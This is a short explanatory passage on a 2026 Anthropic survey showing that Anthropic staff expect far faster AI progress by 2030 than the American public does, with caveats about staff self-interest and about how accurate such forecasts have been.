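The largest comparison comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the subject. It surveyed 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its employees in August 2026, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of the staff but only 39 percent of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of American workers.

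Self-interest or experience could explain this. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of the staff said that it cut the time needed for some task by at least three-quarters, compared with 26 percent of the public. Todd's comparison suggests that believing the companies' forecasts and adding a year would have been more accurate than dismissing them as sales talk. That applies to the past 18 months, when progress was unusually fast, and the company leaders' forecasts would look much worse if progress slowed.

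It may still be unclear in 2030 who was right about the Nobel-level discovery. Two of AlphaFold's developers have already won a Nobel Prize for it, so some of the 39 percent may have thought AI had already made such a discovery when Anthropic asked.
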